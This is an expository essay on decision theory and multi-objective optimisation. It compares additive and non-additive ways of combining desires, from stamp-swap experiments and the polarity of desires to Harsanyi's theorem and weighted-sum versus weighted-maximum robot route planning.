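| get a rare stamp for two rare ones | get four common stamps for a rare one | 7 | 45 | 3 | 45 |

The last row has almost the same structure as Luc's problem. Levelwise tallying predicts that people will choose the second option, but the number who chose it was the same as the number who could not decide.

The experiment is good evidence that people count pros and cons and set them against each other, but weaker evidence that they think in levels. No pair of options set more than four common stamps against a rare one, so an ordinary sum that values a rare stamp at, say, five common ones makes the same prediction as levelwise tallying in all 33 cases. In the first row, 21% refused to give four common stamps for a rare one, apparently letting several small losses outweigh a large gain, which levelwise tallying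 never does.

Bonnefon and colleagues regard the second and fourth rows as the rule's main failure. Levelwise tallying predicts indifference in the second row and the swap in the fourth, but participants disliked combining a strong pro with a strong con. One explanation is the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it. That would apply to stamps but not to a terribly reviewed film by a favourite director, because nobody gives anything away to see it.

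Under an additive rule, equal loss aversion for every stamp cannot explain the whole pattern. Let d be the loss from giving up a rare stamp minus the gain from receiving one. In the third row, 73% made a swap that came with an extra common stamp, so for them the gain from a common stamp exceeded d. In the fourth row, 45% gave away a common stamp to avoid a swap, so for them the loss of a common stamp was smaller than d. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% made both choices, because the two figures add up to 118%. For those people, losing a common stamp must matter less than gaining one, while losing a rare stamp matters more than gaining one.

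This fits a hypothesis from the psychologist John Cacioppo and his colleagues, which Bonnefon and colleagues discuss. Under this hypothesis, negative reactions are stronger than positive ones when the stakes are high and weaker when the stakes are low. The evidence from the two rows is indirect, however, because none of the 33 choices set a weak pro directly against a weak con.

### Wanting and rejecting the same thing

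An agent has to record what it wants and what it rejects before it can weigh them. In *A Logical Framework to Represent and Reason about Graded Preferences and Intentions*, Casali, Godo and Sierra give every statement two separate numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how satisfied the agent would be if the statement were true, and the other measures how strongly the agent rejects it. If both are 0, the agent is indifferent. In their example, María wants a holiday in the mountains to degree 0.8 and one with rafting to degree 0.6. She wants the two together to degree 0.95, and rejects, to degree 0.7, travelling more than 1,000 km from Buenos Aires.

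They offer three optional conditions for keeping such a list consistent:

- The agent may not desire both a statement and its opposite, or reject both.
- The desire for a world may not exceed 1 minus the degree to which the agent rejects it.
- The agent may not desire a world at all if it rejects that world to any degree.

When María breaks her ankle, she rejects climbing completely. The first condition lets her keep her earlier desire to climb alongside this rejection, but the other two don't.

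María's original list also breaks the stricter conditions. In this logic, a desire for mountains applies to every possible mountain holiday, including one 1,200 km away. That holiday is desirable to at least 0.8 and rejected to at least 0.7, which breaks the second condition (0.8 is more than 0.3) and the third. María would have to give up or weaken one of two ordinary wishes. If she wants to weigh the mountains against the distance, she needs a logic that lets the same holiday be both attractive and unattractive.

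### Acquiring and dropping desires

So far the list of desires has been fixed, but people can acquire new desires and lose old ones. A desire that someone doesn't have brings neither gain nor loss, just like a desire whose condition is not met. If we judge a change of desires by the total it produces, the wine formula applies again, with having the desire as the condition. A new desire with probability p of fulfilment is worth p·g − (1 − p)·l.

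| Polarity | Acquire a desire if | Drop a desire if |
|---|---|---|
| gain only | there is any chance of fulfilling it | never an advantage |
| loss only | never an advantage | there is any chance of violating it |
| equal gain and loss | fulfilment is more likely than not | violation is more likely than not |

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends the loss-only view, which he calls antifrustrationism. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having that preference. On this view, creating a desire and satisfying it does no good, while creating one and leaving it unsatisfied does harm.

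If fulfilling a desire counts as a gain, the easiest way to improve a life is to want things that are certain to happen. A pill that made someone strongly want water to be wet would make them better off. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that such desires are a problem for theories that define well-being as getting what one wants. He also argues that these theories need a principle for aggregating desires, and distinguishes four options.

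Gains from new desires can also compensate for violating old ones. Suppose the landlord of the noisy flat A could give the flat-hunter three new desires, each certain to be fulfilled and each with a gain of 2. The total gain of 6 would exceed the loss of 5 from the noise, so the flat-hunter would count as better off, even after objecting to the procedure. One could reply that only desires the person would welcome should count. This would protect the flat-hunter, but it would not exclude the wet-water pill for someone happy to take it.

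The loss-only view avoids both problems, but it implies that nobody can be better off than an agent with no desires, because that agent's total is 0 and no total can exceed 0. Someone with a hundred fulfilled desires and one slightly frustrated one is therefore worse off than someone who wants nothing. If we add up the totals of everyone alive, an empty world is better than a world of happy people with a few disappointments. A defender can accept this and say it seems wrong only because we imagine the empty world as a deprivation, when nobody is there to be deprived. Most people would probably rather give up the view.

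The loss-only view also makes it too attractive to drop desires. Few parents would take a pill that removed their desire for a seriously ill child to recover, even though it would remove the risk of a large loss. A parent may also want to go on caring about the child, in which case losing that concern would count as a loss. But a stronger pill could remove both desires at once, and the total would again be 0.

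The parent's refusal is easier to explain if people judge a change of desires by the desires they have now. The pill does nothing for the child, so the parent's present desires give no reason to take it. It might even do harm, since a parent who no longer cared would stop looking for a cure. The list of desires used for the evaluation is then fixed again, so the polarity of unconditional desires stops mattering under addition. This is a good account of how an agent decides what to do with its own desires, but it does not settle whether it is good to create someone new, who has no present desires to consult.

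### The zero level

All these comparisons assume a point at which a desire contributes nothing, but a preference ranking does not contain one. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for three worlds represent the same ranking as −1, −2 and −3, although every world is good in the first case and bad in the second. Methods that use choices between gambles give more information, because they also measure how large the differences between worlds are. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the resulting utilities lie on an interval scale, which has an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius scale.

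In *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, Pruss (2025) explains why this matters for the view that we should maximise everyone's total desire satisfaction. On that view, adding a person is good if their satisfaction is positive and bad if it is negative. Adding a constant to all of a person's utilities changes none of their preferences, but it can change whether their satisfaction is positive or negative. Two people could therefore make identical choices throughout their lives, and the view could still count adding one of them as good and adding the other as bad.

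A zero level can also create a paradox. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, considers a theory of welfare in which satisfied desires add their intensity to a total, frustrated desires subtract theirs, and a person is badly off if the total is below zero. Suppose someone's other desires add up to 1, and this person also wants to be badly off, with intensity 3. If that desire is satisfied, the total is 4 and the person is not badly off, so the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, the total is −2 and the person is badly off, so it is satisfied. Changing the polarity only changes which totals produce the paradox. If satisfying the desire adds 3 and frustrating it subtracts nothing, the case is consistent when the other desires add up to 1 but contradictory when they add up to −1.

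To locate the zero from the wine drinker's behaviour, we have to know how they feel about restaurants apart from the wine, even though staying at home provides a neutral point of comparison. Someone whose loss is twice as large as the gain will go out only when the probability of wine, p, is above two thirds. Someone who has equal gains and losses but slightly dislikes restaurants could do the same. With a gain and a loss of 3 each and a dislike of 1, going out is worth 3p − 3(1 − p) − 1, which is also zero when p is two thirds.

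Pruss draws a similar conclusion about desires in general. Choices reveal preferences, and anything more to a desire seems to require something like a felt intensity. He doubts that we can put numbers on such intensities. Without those numbers, it is hard to say whether a new desire that is sure to be fulfilled would make a person better off, even if we know everything the person would choose.

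## A coin toss between two desires: aggregation under uncertainty

Someone has two equally strong desires and must choose between two gambles on a fair coin. Gamble X fulfils one desire on heads and the other on tails. Gamble Y fulfils both desires on heads and neither on tails. If a fulfilled desire counts as 1 and an unfulfilled one as 0, (1, 0) is the world where only the first desire is fulfilled.

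| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Average sum | Average of the less fulfilled desire | Average of the better fulfilled desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each desire has an even chance of being fulfilled under both gambles, so an additive agent is indifferent. An agent that scores each world by its less fulfilled desire, as the worst-violation rule does, prefers Y, because X always leaves one desire unfulfilled. An agent that scores each world by its better fulfilled desire prefers X, because X always fulfils one.

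The cautious agent could instead work out the average for each desire first and then take the smaller average. Both desires average 0.5 under X and under Y, so the two gambles now tie. The agent no longer prefers Y, even though its desires and its use of the minimum are the same as before.

### Averaging first or aggregating first

The two orders have names in multi-objective learning, where a program learns to pursue several goals at once. A return is the total a course of action yields over time, with a separate entry for each goal. Scalarising a return means turning its entries into one number. Let v be the return, u the aggregation rule and E the probability-weighted average.

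- Expected scalarised return (ESR) is E[u(v)]: aggregate within each outcome, then average.
- Scalarised expected return (SER) is u(E[v]): average each goal separately, then aggregate.

*AETDICE* (2026) notes that a weighted sum gives the same result in either order. No other rule does. A rule that averages first has only the averages (0.5, 0.5) to work with, so it must rank X and Y equally. A rule that aggregates first ranks them equally only if

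u(1, 1) + u(0, 0) = u(1, 0) + u(0, 1)

Rearranging gives u(1, 1) − u(0, 1) = u(1, 0) − u(0, 0), so fulfilling the first desire adds the same amount whether or not the second is fulfilled, which makes the rule additive. The result extends to longer lists and to desires that come in degrees. If the order never matters, the value of any mixture of two returns must be the same mixture of their values, and only weighted sums, with or without a constant, have this property.

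The order of averaging and applying the rule can also reverse a strict preference. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers and colleagues, 2014), one action leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal chances, and another leads to (1, 1) for certain. The rule multiplies the two entries. Averaging first gives the risky action 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the safe one 1. Multiplying first gives the risky action 0, whichever way it turns out, and the safe one 1.

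Roijers and colleagues recommend averaging first when the agent will repeat the same course of action many times and the returns accumulate. For example, if the agent takes gamble X 100 times, each desire comes true about 50 times, and the less fulfilled one comes true 46 times on average. Under Y, both desires always come true equally often, 50 times on average. The gap between X and Y is then 0.04 per round, compared with 0.5 for a single round, and it falls to 0.004 with 10,000 rounds. Averaging first treats this gap as zero, which is nearly right in the long run.

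Aggregating first is more appropriate if the agent tosses only once, or if results do not accumulate across rounds. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a patient who goes through a treatment once and gains nothing from a good average across other patients. They knew of no work on such problems that aggregated first. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe averaging first and aggregating first as both widely used. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), averaging first is more common in multi-objective learning, and aggregating first in the theory of games with several objectives.

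In a single choice, an agent that takes the minimum of the averages values gamble X at 0.5, although both possible results are worth 0. It would rather toss the coin than have either result for certain, and after the coin landed it would want to toss again. This may make sense when the coin decides which of two people gets a kidney, because the toss gives both a fair chance. It makes much less sense for two desires of one person, because having had a chance of being fulfilled doesn't make an unfulfilled desire any less unfulfilled.

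Mertens and colleagues add a third order, which aggregates at every step and then adds up the results over time. They argue that one problem can call for all three. In their example, three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, and harm rises steeply at around 25 units in a day and 400 in a month, then levels off. Leaving out random variation, the most skilled worker takes in 17.5 units a day on the worst task, and the other two would take in 28 and 56. If only daily harm counts, the most skilled worker should always do that task, but 30 days of it add up to 525 units, well past 400. On a scale where 1 is the most harm one worker can suffer, the three workers' monthly doses then cause a total harm of about 1.08. The total is slightly lower, about 1.02, if the least skilled worker always does the worst task, because harm levels off at high doses and the other two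 workers are largely spared. An agent that judges by totals must also keep track of the doses so far, since today's best assignment depends on them.

Under uncertainty, the worst-violation rule also loses one of its attractions, because it needs the sizes of the losses and not just their order. Suppose the flat-hunter can take a flat whose largest loss is certain to be 3, or one that is perfect except for an even chance of a noisy neighbour. If noise is a loss of 5, the risky flat has an average largest loss of 2.5, so the flat-hunter takes it. If noise is a loss of 7, the average is 3.5 and the flat-hunter takes the safe flat, although noise is the larger loss in both cases.

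The additive rule gives the same result in either order only because the agent averages. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats the two orders as special cases of a more general choice, in which another measure of risk can replace the average. Suppose the agent judges each gamble by its worst case. If it adds first, X is worth 1, because X always fulfils one desire, and Y is worth 0. If it finds the worst case for each desire first and then adds, both gambles are worth 0.

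### When utilities add

Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most procedures for rating people and products rely on additivity, often without stating it. He defined the assumption by indifference between certain pairs of gambles. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, call the condition additive independence. An attribute is a feature that can take different levels, such as rent or noise. For any levels a and a′ of one attribute and b and b′ of another, the agent must be indifferent between

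- an even chance of (a, b) or (a′, b′)
- an even chance of (a, b′) or (a′, b)

Each level of an attribute has the same probability in both gambles, and the gambles differ only in which levels occur together. Gambles Y and X are such a pair, and they are the only pair that needs checking when there are two yes-or-no desires.

The theorem is that an agent that maximises expected utility has an additive utility function exactly when it judges gambles by each attribute's own chances. One direction is simple: the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and each of those depends on one attribute alone. For the other direction, choose a reference outcome (a₀, b₀) and set its utility at 0. Applying the condition to it and any outcome (a, b) gives

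½u(a, b) + ½ × 0 = ½u(a, b₀) + ½u(a₀, b)

Doubling both sides gives u(a, b) = u(a, b₀) + u(a₀, b), a sum with one term for each attribute. The proof holds even if the attributes don't vary smoothly, so it applies to a parking space as well as to rent.

This condition is stronger than the cancellation conditions for additive rankings without gambles. If an agent ranks satisfying both desires above satisfying either one alone, and either one alone above neither, its ranking fits a sum with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The agent may still prefer Y to X, and its choices between guaranteed outcomes would not reveal this.

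### Complements and substitutes

A weaker condition allows some interaction between desires. Two attributes are mutually utility independent if the agent's preferences among gambles on one do not depend on the level of the other. For example, a flat-hunter takes the same risks with the rent in a quiet flat as in a noisy one. Changing the noise level can then only stretch or shift the utility scale for rent, and changing the rent can only do the same to the scale for noise. Abdellaoui and Gonzales, following the decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa, show that this leaves room for just one extra term:

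u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K k₁k₂ u₁u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1, k₁ is the utility of fulfilling only the first desire, and k₂ is the utility of fulfilling only the second. Fulfilling both has utility 1, so K = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂). This is called the multiplicative form because, when K is not zero, 1 + Ku is the product of 1 + Kk₁u₁ and 1 + Kk₂u₂.

| k₁ and k₂ | K | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
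| 0.4 each | 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 each | −0.82 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If fulfilling either desire alone is worth 0.4, the desires are complements, like a concert ticket and a train to the concert. Fulfilling both brings a bonus of 0.2, so the agent prefers Y. If fulfilling either alone is worth 0.7, they are substitutes, like a train and a bus home from the concert. Fulfilling the second adds only 0.3, so the agent prefers X. Y is always worth 0.5, and X is worth as much as one fulfilled desire alone. The two extreme rules at the start of this example give the lowest and highest values for X, which is worth 0 if the agent judges by the less fulfilled desire and 1 if it judges by the more fulfilled one.

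To find k₁, one can compare fulfilling only the first desire for certain with a gamble that fulfills either both desires or neither. If the two options are equally good when the chance of fulfilling both is 40%, then k₁ is 0.4. The same comparison for the second desire gives another chance, and if the two chances add up to 100%, the agent's utility is additive.

This test assumes that people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities, but Abdellaoui and Gonzales report many experiments in which they did not. Suppose someone treats an even chance as a 0.45 chance, and the two desires simply add, at 0.5 each. This person values Y at 0.45 and X at 0.5, because X is certain to fulfil one of the desires. A preference for X therefore does not by itself show that the desires are substitutes.

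With three or more desires, the multiplicative form has a single K, so the desires must all be complements or all be substitutes. It cannot describe someone who wants a concert ticket, a train there and a bus there, since the train and the bus are substitutes but each complements the ticket. A more general form has a separate interaction term for each pair and another for all three together. The number of terms roughly doubles with each added desire. Abdellaoui and Gonzales note that Keeney and Raiffa advise using only the additive and multiplicative forms for four or more attributes.

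### From unanimity to a weighted sum

The best-known argument for adding utilities, from Harsanyi's (1955) *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, is about evaluating options for a group of people. His theorem assumes that each member's preferences and the overall evaluation follow expected utility theory. It also assumes a Pareto condition, which says that if every member is indifferent between two options, the overall evaluation must rank them equally. These assumptions imply that the overall utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the evaluation must also follow every unanimous preference, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

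The proof rests on the same fact as the result about the order of averaging. The Pareto condition makes the overall value of a gamble depend only on the members' expected utilities, as it does when one averages first. Expected utility theory makes that value the average of the overall values of the possible results, as it is when one aggregates first. Only a weighted sum satisfies both. The theorem does not determine the weights, and since the scale of each member's utility is arbitrary, doubling one member's numbers halves that member's weight.

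To apply the theorem to desires instead of people, we need a separate ranking of gambles for each desire. For a yes-or-no desire, we can rank gambles by how likely they are to fulfil it. The ranking for a conditional desire also depends on the desire's polarity, which the theorem cannot determine.

The Pareto condition then requires the agent to be indifferent between any two gambles that give every desire the same chances. That includes X and Y, so the condition already amounts to additive independence. The condition is easier to defend for people than for desires. If everyone affected is indifferent between two options, no one seems to have grounds to complain about either, although someone who cares about equality may still prefer Y because it never leaves one person with everything and the other with nothing. With desires, one agent lives with the whole result, and someone who wants the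 concert ticket and the train has an obvious reason to care whether they come together.

A defender of addition can reply that if the agent cares about having both things, "the ticket and the train" is a further desire and belongs on the list. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a sum again gives the right values, and the Pareto condition no longer compares X with Y, because Y gives the third desire an even chance and X gives it none. This reply keeps the theorem true but makes it much less significant, because, as in the hiring case, a sum can fit any utility function if the list may include a desire for every combination. Harsanyi's argument therefore gives an agent a reason to add only if the agent has some other reason to leave such desires off the list.

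### If the Pareto condition nearly holds

Few agents would meet the Pareto condition exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) weakens it: if every member finds option A at least as good as option B, the overall utility of A may still be lower than that of B, but by at most ε. Nascimento proves that an overall utility meets this weaker condition exactly when some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, is within ε/2 of it for every option. An agent that violates the Pareto condition only slightly therefore still evaluates options approximately by adding up weighted utilities.

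The theorem is about people, but the coin toss shows what it implies for desires. For the agent with k₁ = k₂ = 0.4, the largest violation is the preference for Y over X, which has size 0.1. The nearest sum gives each desire a weight of 0.5 and subtracts 0.05 from the total:

| World | Agent's utility | Nearest sum |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.05 |
| one | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| both | 1 | 0.95 |

The sum is off by exactly 0.05 in every world. If the sums for two gambles differ by more than 0.1, the agent ranks the gambles in the same order as the sums. For closer pairs, the order may differ, and the sums for X and Y are equal. For the agent with 0.7 each, the error is 0.1. For an agent that judges each world by whichever desire is less fulfilled, the error is 0.25, a quarter of the range from the worst world to the best.

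A violation may also have nothing to do with how the desires combine. In one of Nascimento's examples, every member is indifferent between two outcomes, but the overall evaluation distinguishes them. Similarly, suppose a flat-hunter lists only the desire for quiet, but values a noisy flat at 0, a quiet one at 0.8 and a quiet one with a balcony at 1. Both quiet flats fulfil the listed desire, so the preference for the balcony is a violation of size 0.2. Any sum over the list gives the two quiet flats the same value, so it must be off by at least 0.1 for one of them. Adding the desire for a balcony to the list fixes this without changing the rule for combining the desires.

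## A robot's route: compromises that a weighted sum never selects

A delivery robot can take one of three routes. Each has a delay, in minutes behind the fastest route, and a risk score from 0 to 10. Route P is fast and risky, at (0, 10), route R is slow and safe, at (10, 0), and route Q is a compromise, at (6, 6). The robot's designer gives delay a weight w between 0 and 1, and risk the remaining weight, 1 − w.

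The weighted sum of losses is 10(1 − w) for P, 10w for R, and 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6 for Q. Either w or 1 − w is at most ½, so the smaller of the sums for P and R is at most 5. The robot therefore never takes Q, whatever the weights, even though Q is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other route has a smaller loss on one desire without a larger loss on the other.

The weighted maximum scores a route by its larger weighted loss. This is the worst-violation rule applied to losses that come in degrees. P and R score the same as before, because each has only one loss above zero, but Q now scores the larger of 6w and 6(1 − w).

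| w | P, either rule | R, either rule | Q by sum | Q by maximum | Choice by sum | Choice by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4.2 | R | R |
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3.6 | R | Q |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | P or R | Q |
| 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3.6 | P | Q |
| 0.7 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4.2 | P | P |

The maximum selects Q for every w between 0.375, where 6(1 − w) equals 10w, and 0.625, where 6w equals 10(1 − w).

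This problem didn't arise with the flats, because each flat either fulfilled a desire or violated it. With one weight per desire, we can make any Pareto-optimal flat the best by giving large weights to the desires it fulfils and tiny weights to those it violates. Any other flat then violates a heavily weighted desire, unless it violates exactly the same desires. This doesn't work for Q, which does moderately badly on both costs.

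### Straight lines and corners

We can plot each route with time on one axis and risk on the other. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. To find the route with the lowest sum, we slide this line towards zero, keeping its slope fixed, until it reaches the last route. The segment from P to R lies between Q and zero, so the line always passes Q before it reaches at least one of P and R.

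In general, a weighted sum can select only options on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all possible outcomes. *ParetoChat* (2026) traces the weighted sum to Zadeh's work of 1963, and calls a Pareto-optimal option "supported" if some weighted sum selects it and "unsupported" otherwise. A compromise at (4, 4) would be supported, because the sum would choose it for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

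Under a weighted maximum, the points that score below a given value form a rectangle with one corner at zero. The opposite corner can reach into a dent where a straight line can't. The designer can select a particular Pareto-optimal option with positive costs by setting the weights inversely proportional to those costs, so that the option's weighted costs are all equal. Another option could then score lower only if every one of its costs were lower, which Pareto optimality rules out. This method gives equal weights for Q and w = ⅓ for a slower, safer compromise at (8, 4).

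*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), which compares such rules for designing structures, explains when a weighted sum is enough. Suppose the set of possible outcomes is expanded to include every outcome that is worse than one of them. If the expanded set is convex, meaning it has no dents, every Pareto-optimal option has the lowest weighted sum for some choice of weights, though it may tie with others.

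Adjusting w therefore can't make the robot take Q. A designer who wants that route has to change the rule or, as in the hiring case, the list of things added up. For example, adding a penalty of 2 to any route whose time or risk exceeds 8 would give Q the lowest total at equal weights, 6 against 7.

A weighted sum never selects Q, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the costs represent. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a mining company with three possible sites. Two yield one mineral each, and the third yields some of both but less overall. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it serves clients with different interests, and no set of prices represents that preference. But if the company only wants money and sells at market prices, a weighted sum is the right rule, and one of the single-mineral sites may earn more than the mixed site whatever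 the prices are. Similarly, the robot has no reason to take Q if a minute of delay is always worth the same amount of risk.

### What the maximum loses

The weighted maximum tends to produce ties, like the worst-violation rule. Suppose a fourth route, S, costs (6, 4). It takes as long as Q and is safer, so Q is no longer Pareto-optimal. At equal weights, both still score 3.

The usual repair is to add a small multiple of the plain sum of costs, giving

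score = the largest weighted cost + ρ × (time + risk)

where ρ is a small positive number. With ρ = 0.01, S scores 3.10 and Q scores 3.12, so the robot takes S. The added term has to stay small. With only the original three routes, it narrows the range of weights that select Q by ρ/8 at each end. At ρ = 0.01 this hardly matters, but at ρ = 1 nothing is left of the range.

The maximum's choice also depends on where each scale starts. If every route needs ten minutes of loading, the sum's choice doesn't change, since every total rises by 10w. But P is now at (10, 10), Q at (16, 6) and R at (20, 0), so at equal weights their weighted maximums are 5, 8 and 10, and the rule chooses P. The *Survey* describes a version called the Tchebycheff function, which measures each result's distance from an optimistic reference point. Measuring time from the fastest route, as in the original example, has the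 same effect.

### Planning with each rule

*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) compares the two rules on robot planning. A planner has a start, a set of acceptable end points, and constraints such as obstacles and the limits of the robot's movement. Each of several cost functions assigns a number to every possible path. Wilde and colleagues wanted a planner that could return any Pareto-optimal path for some setting of its weights.

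They point out that the weighted maximum with the small added sum meets this requirement and has no more weights to set than the weighted sum. They also claim that the weighted sum reaches strictly fewer paths whenever at least one cost is not a convex, continuous function of the path. A cost is convex if the cost of a blend of two paths is never higher than the same blend of their costs. Closeness to obstacles is not convex, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and one to its right may run into the obstacle.

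This claim is slightly too strong. If the shortest path is also the safest, both rules select it, however irregular the cost functions are. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) restate the result with the right condition, that the set of Pareto-optimal trade-offs itself must be non-convex.

Wilde and colleagues ran four comparisons, sampling 200 sets of weights for each rule:

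- In "Obstacles", the robot goes around or between two obstacles, and the costs are path length and closeness to an obstacle.
- In "Driver", a self-driving car shares a three-lane road with a human driver. The four costs concern its heading, its position in the lane, its speed and its distance from the other car.
- In the two "Graph" problems, the robot moves through a network of 1,000 points. The costs are length and closeness to obstacles, which the first problem adds up along the path and the second measures at the closest point.

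The researchers measured the largest gap between a Pareto-optimal trade-off and the nearest one found. They also measured coverage, the share of all conceivable cost combinations that at least one of the paths found improves on. For P, Q and R, with costs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, finding only P and R leaves a gap of 0.72 and coverage of 0. Finding Q as well reduces the gap to 0 and raises coverage to 0.16.

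| Problem | Gap, sum | Gap, maximum | Coverage, sum | Coverage, maximum | Paths, sum | Paths, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 9 | 17 |
| Driver | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 22 | 29 |
| Graph 1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 11 | 40 |
| Graph 2 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 6 | 10 |

The weighted maximum does better on every measure, though it barely improves coverage in the Driver problem. That problem provides the weakest evidence, because the solver for continuous movement can miss the best path under either rule. The Obstacles problem provides stronger evidence. Many of its Pareto-optimal paths pass between the two obstacles and few go around them, but the weighted sum finds only a small part of this range. Trying more weights would not fill the gaps caused by dents in the Pareto front.

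Kalavadia and colleagues found a larger difference on a network of 500 points in a cluttered building. Over 2,000 random weight settings, the sum produced 15 Pareto-optimal paths and the maximum produced 69. When they added a penalty for entering risky zones as a third objective, the sum produced 37 and the maximum 74, and the coverage was almost the same (0.77 and 0.79). Smith is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent check.

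They also prove a limit on how badly the weighted sum's choice can score when paths are judged by their largest weighted cost. With n costs and the same weights for both rules, it scores at most n times the lowest possible score, M. The path that scores M has n weighted costs of at most M each, so its weighted sum is at most nM. The sum's choice has a weighted sum no higher than that, and its largest weighted cost can't exceed its weighted sum. In the three-route example with equal weights, the sum's choice scores 5 and Q scores 3, a ratio of 1.67. If Q were only slightly worse than (5, 5), the ratio would be close to the limit of 2. Changing the sum's weights would not help, because it would still choose P or R.

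### The extra computation

For continuous movement, minimizing the largest weighted cost instead of the weighted sum adds little difficulty. The planner introduces a variable t, requires every weighted cost to be at most t, and minimizes t. In a network it adds much more, because a planner that keeps only the best partial route to each junction can discard the better full route. Suppose two partial routes reach the same junction, one at a cost of (5, 0) and the other at (3, 3), and the rest of the way costs (0, 5). With both weights at 1/2, the second route has the lower maximum at the junction, 1.5 compared with 2.5. At the destination the totals are (5, 5) and (3, 8), so the first route has the lower maximum, 2.5 compared with 4.

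With a sum, the rest of the way adds the same amount to any two partial routes that reach the same junction, so the better one stays better and the planner can keep just one route per junction. With a maximum, the planner can discard a partial route only if another one to the same junction is at least as good on every objective. The number of partial routes it has to keep can grow exponentially, and Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard.

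In tests on a network of 2,000 points, the planner came within 0.1% of the best score when limited to 50 partial routes per point. It took 250 times as long as a standard shortest-path search, though still under three seconds. Adding an estimate of the remaining cost cut this to less than 35 times as long, or under half a second. With that estimate, even five partial routes per point gave nearly optimal results in hardly any extra time.

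Kalavadia and colleagues report much longer times when the weights balance the costs, which usually makes the search harder. Their exact planner took 41.4 seconds on large mazes with two costs, 84.5 seconds on large maps with three, and 1,048.4 seconds for a robot arm moving around a kitchen. Their faster method took 9.1, 6.9 and 2.7 seconds on the same tasks, with average errors of 0.7%, 2.7% and 1.06%. It repeatedly cuts a stretch out of a route and reconnects the ends with the path that a weighted sum with different weights selects. A compromise that no single weighted sum selects can therefore be made of stretches that different weighted sums select, although this is not guaranteed for every network.

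### Knowing which weights to use

*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of the weighted sum's limits. The researchers ran a weighted-sum planner with 101 weight settings in a space with three kinds of route. It found only two clusters of routes, one at each extreme, and missed the compromises between them. Their planner, which tracks many trade-offs at once, found all three kinds in a single run.

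They have reservations about the maximum too, although their experiments don't test it. Each setting of its weights yields one route, and the designer usually can't tell in advance which setting gives the desired trade-off. Wilde and colleagues also leave open how to choose the weights. Making them inversely proportional to costs works only for someone who already knows the costs of the desired route.

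Weights can be hard to choose when one desire should take strict priority over another. Razzaq and colleagues wanted a robot to stay as far from obstacles as possible and to use path length only to break ties. In a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on clearance, a weight of 0.01 on length was too small to shorten the routes reliably, but a weight of 0.05 was large enough to send the robot down a shorter corridor with less clearance.

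They also prove that no utility function can represent strict priorities over two continuous costs. If one did, then for each level of clearance it would give a short route and a long one different utilities, with an interval between them. The intervals for different levels could not overlap, because a route with more clearance always ranks higher. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions. On any one map, some weighted maximum selects the route that strict priorities rank first, because that route is Pareto-optimal, but no fixed weights do so on every map.

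### Mixing P and R

A defender of sums can reply that the robot need not take the same route every time. If it tosses a fair coin between P and R before each trip, its average losses are (5, 5), both lower than Q's, so Q is a poor compromise if only averages matter.

The reply works for any dent, because choosing randomly between two options can give average results anywhere on the straight line between them. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) notes that when an agent may randomise, the average results it can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), a set with a best option for every weighted sum is then enough to build the best mixture under any rule where getting more of a goal is never worse.

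However, a weighted sum gives the robot no reason to mix. At equal weights, always taking P, always taking R and tossing a coin between them all cost 5, and at any other weights one of the two pure routes has a strictly lower cost. To prefer the even mixture, the robot needs another rule, such as minimizing the weighted maximum of the average costs, which is 2.5 for the mixture and 3 for Q. So the reply shows that sums can find the routes worth mixing, but choosing the mixture still requires a different rule.

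It also depends on averaging the costs before applying the rule, which is as doubtful for a single trip as for a single toss between two desires. If the robot applies the weighted maximum before averaging, the mixture costs 5 and Q costs 3. The *Survey* adds that in some cases, such as choosing a patient's treatment, tossing a coin may be inappropriate in itself.

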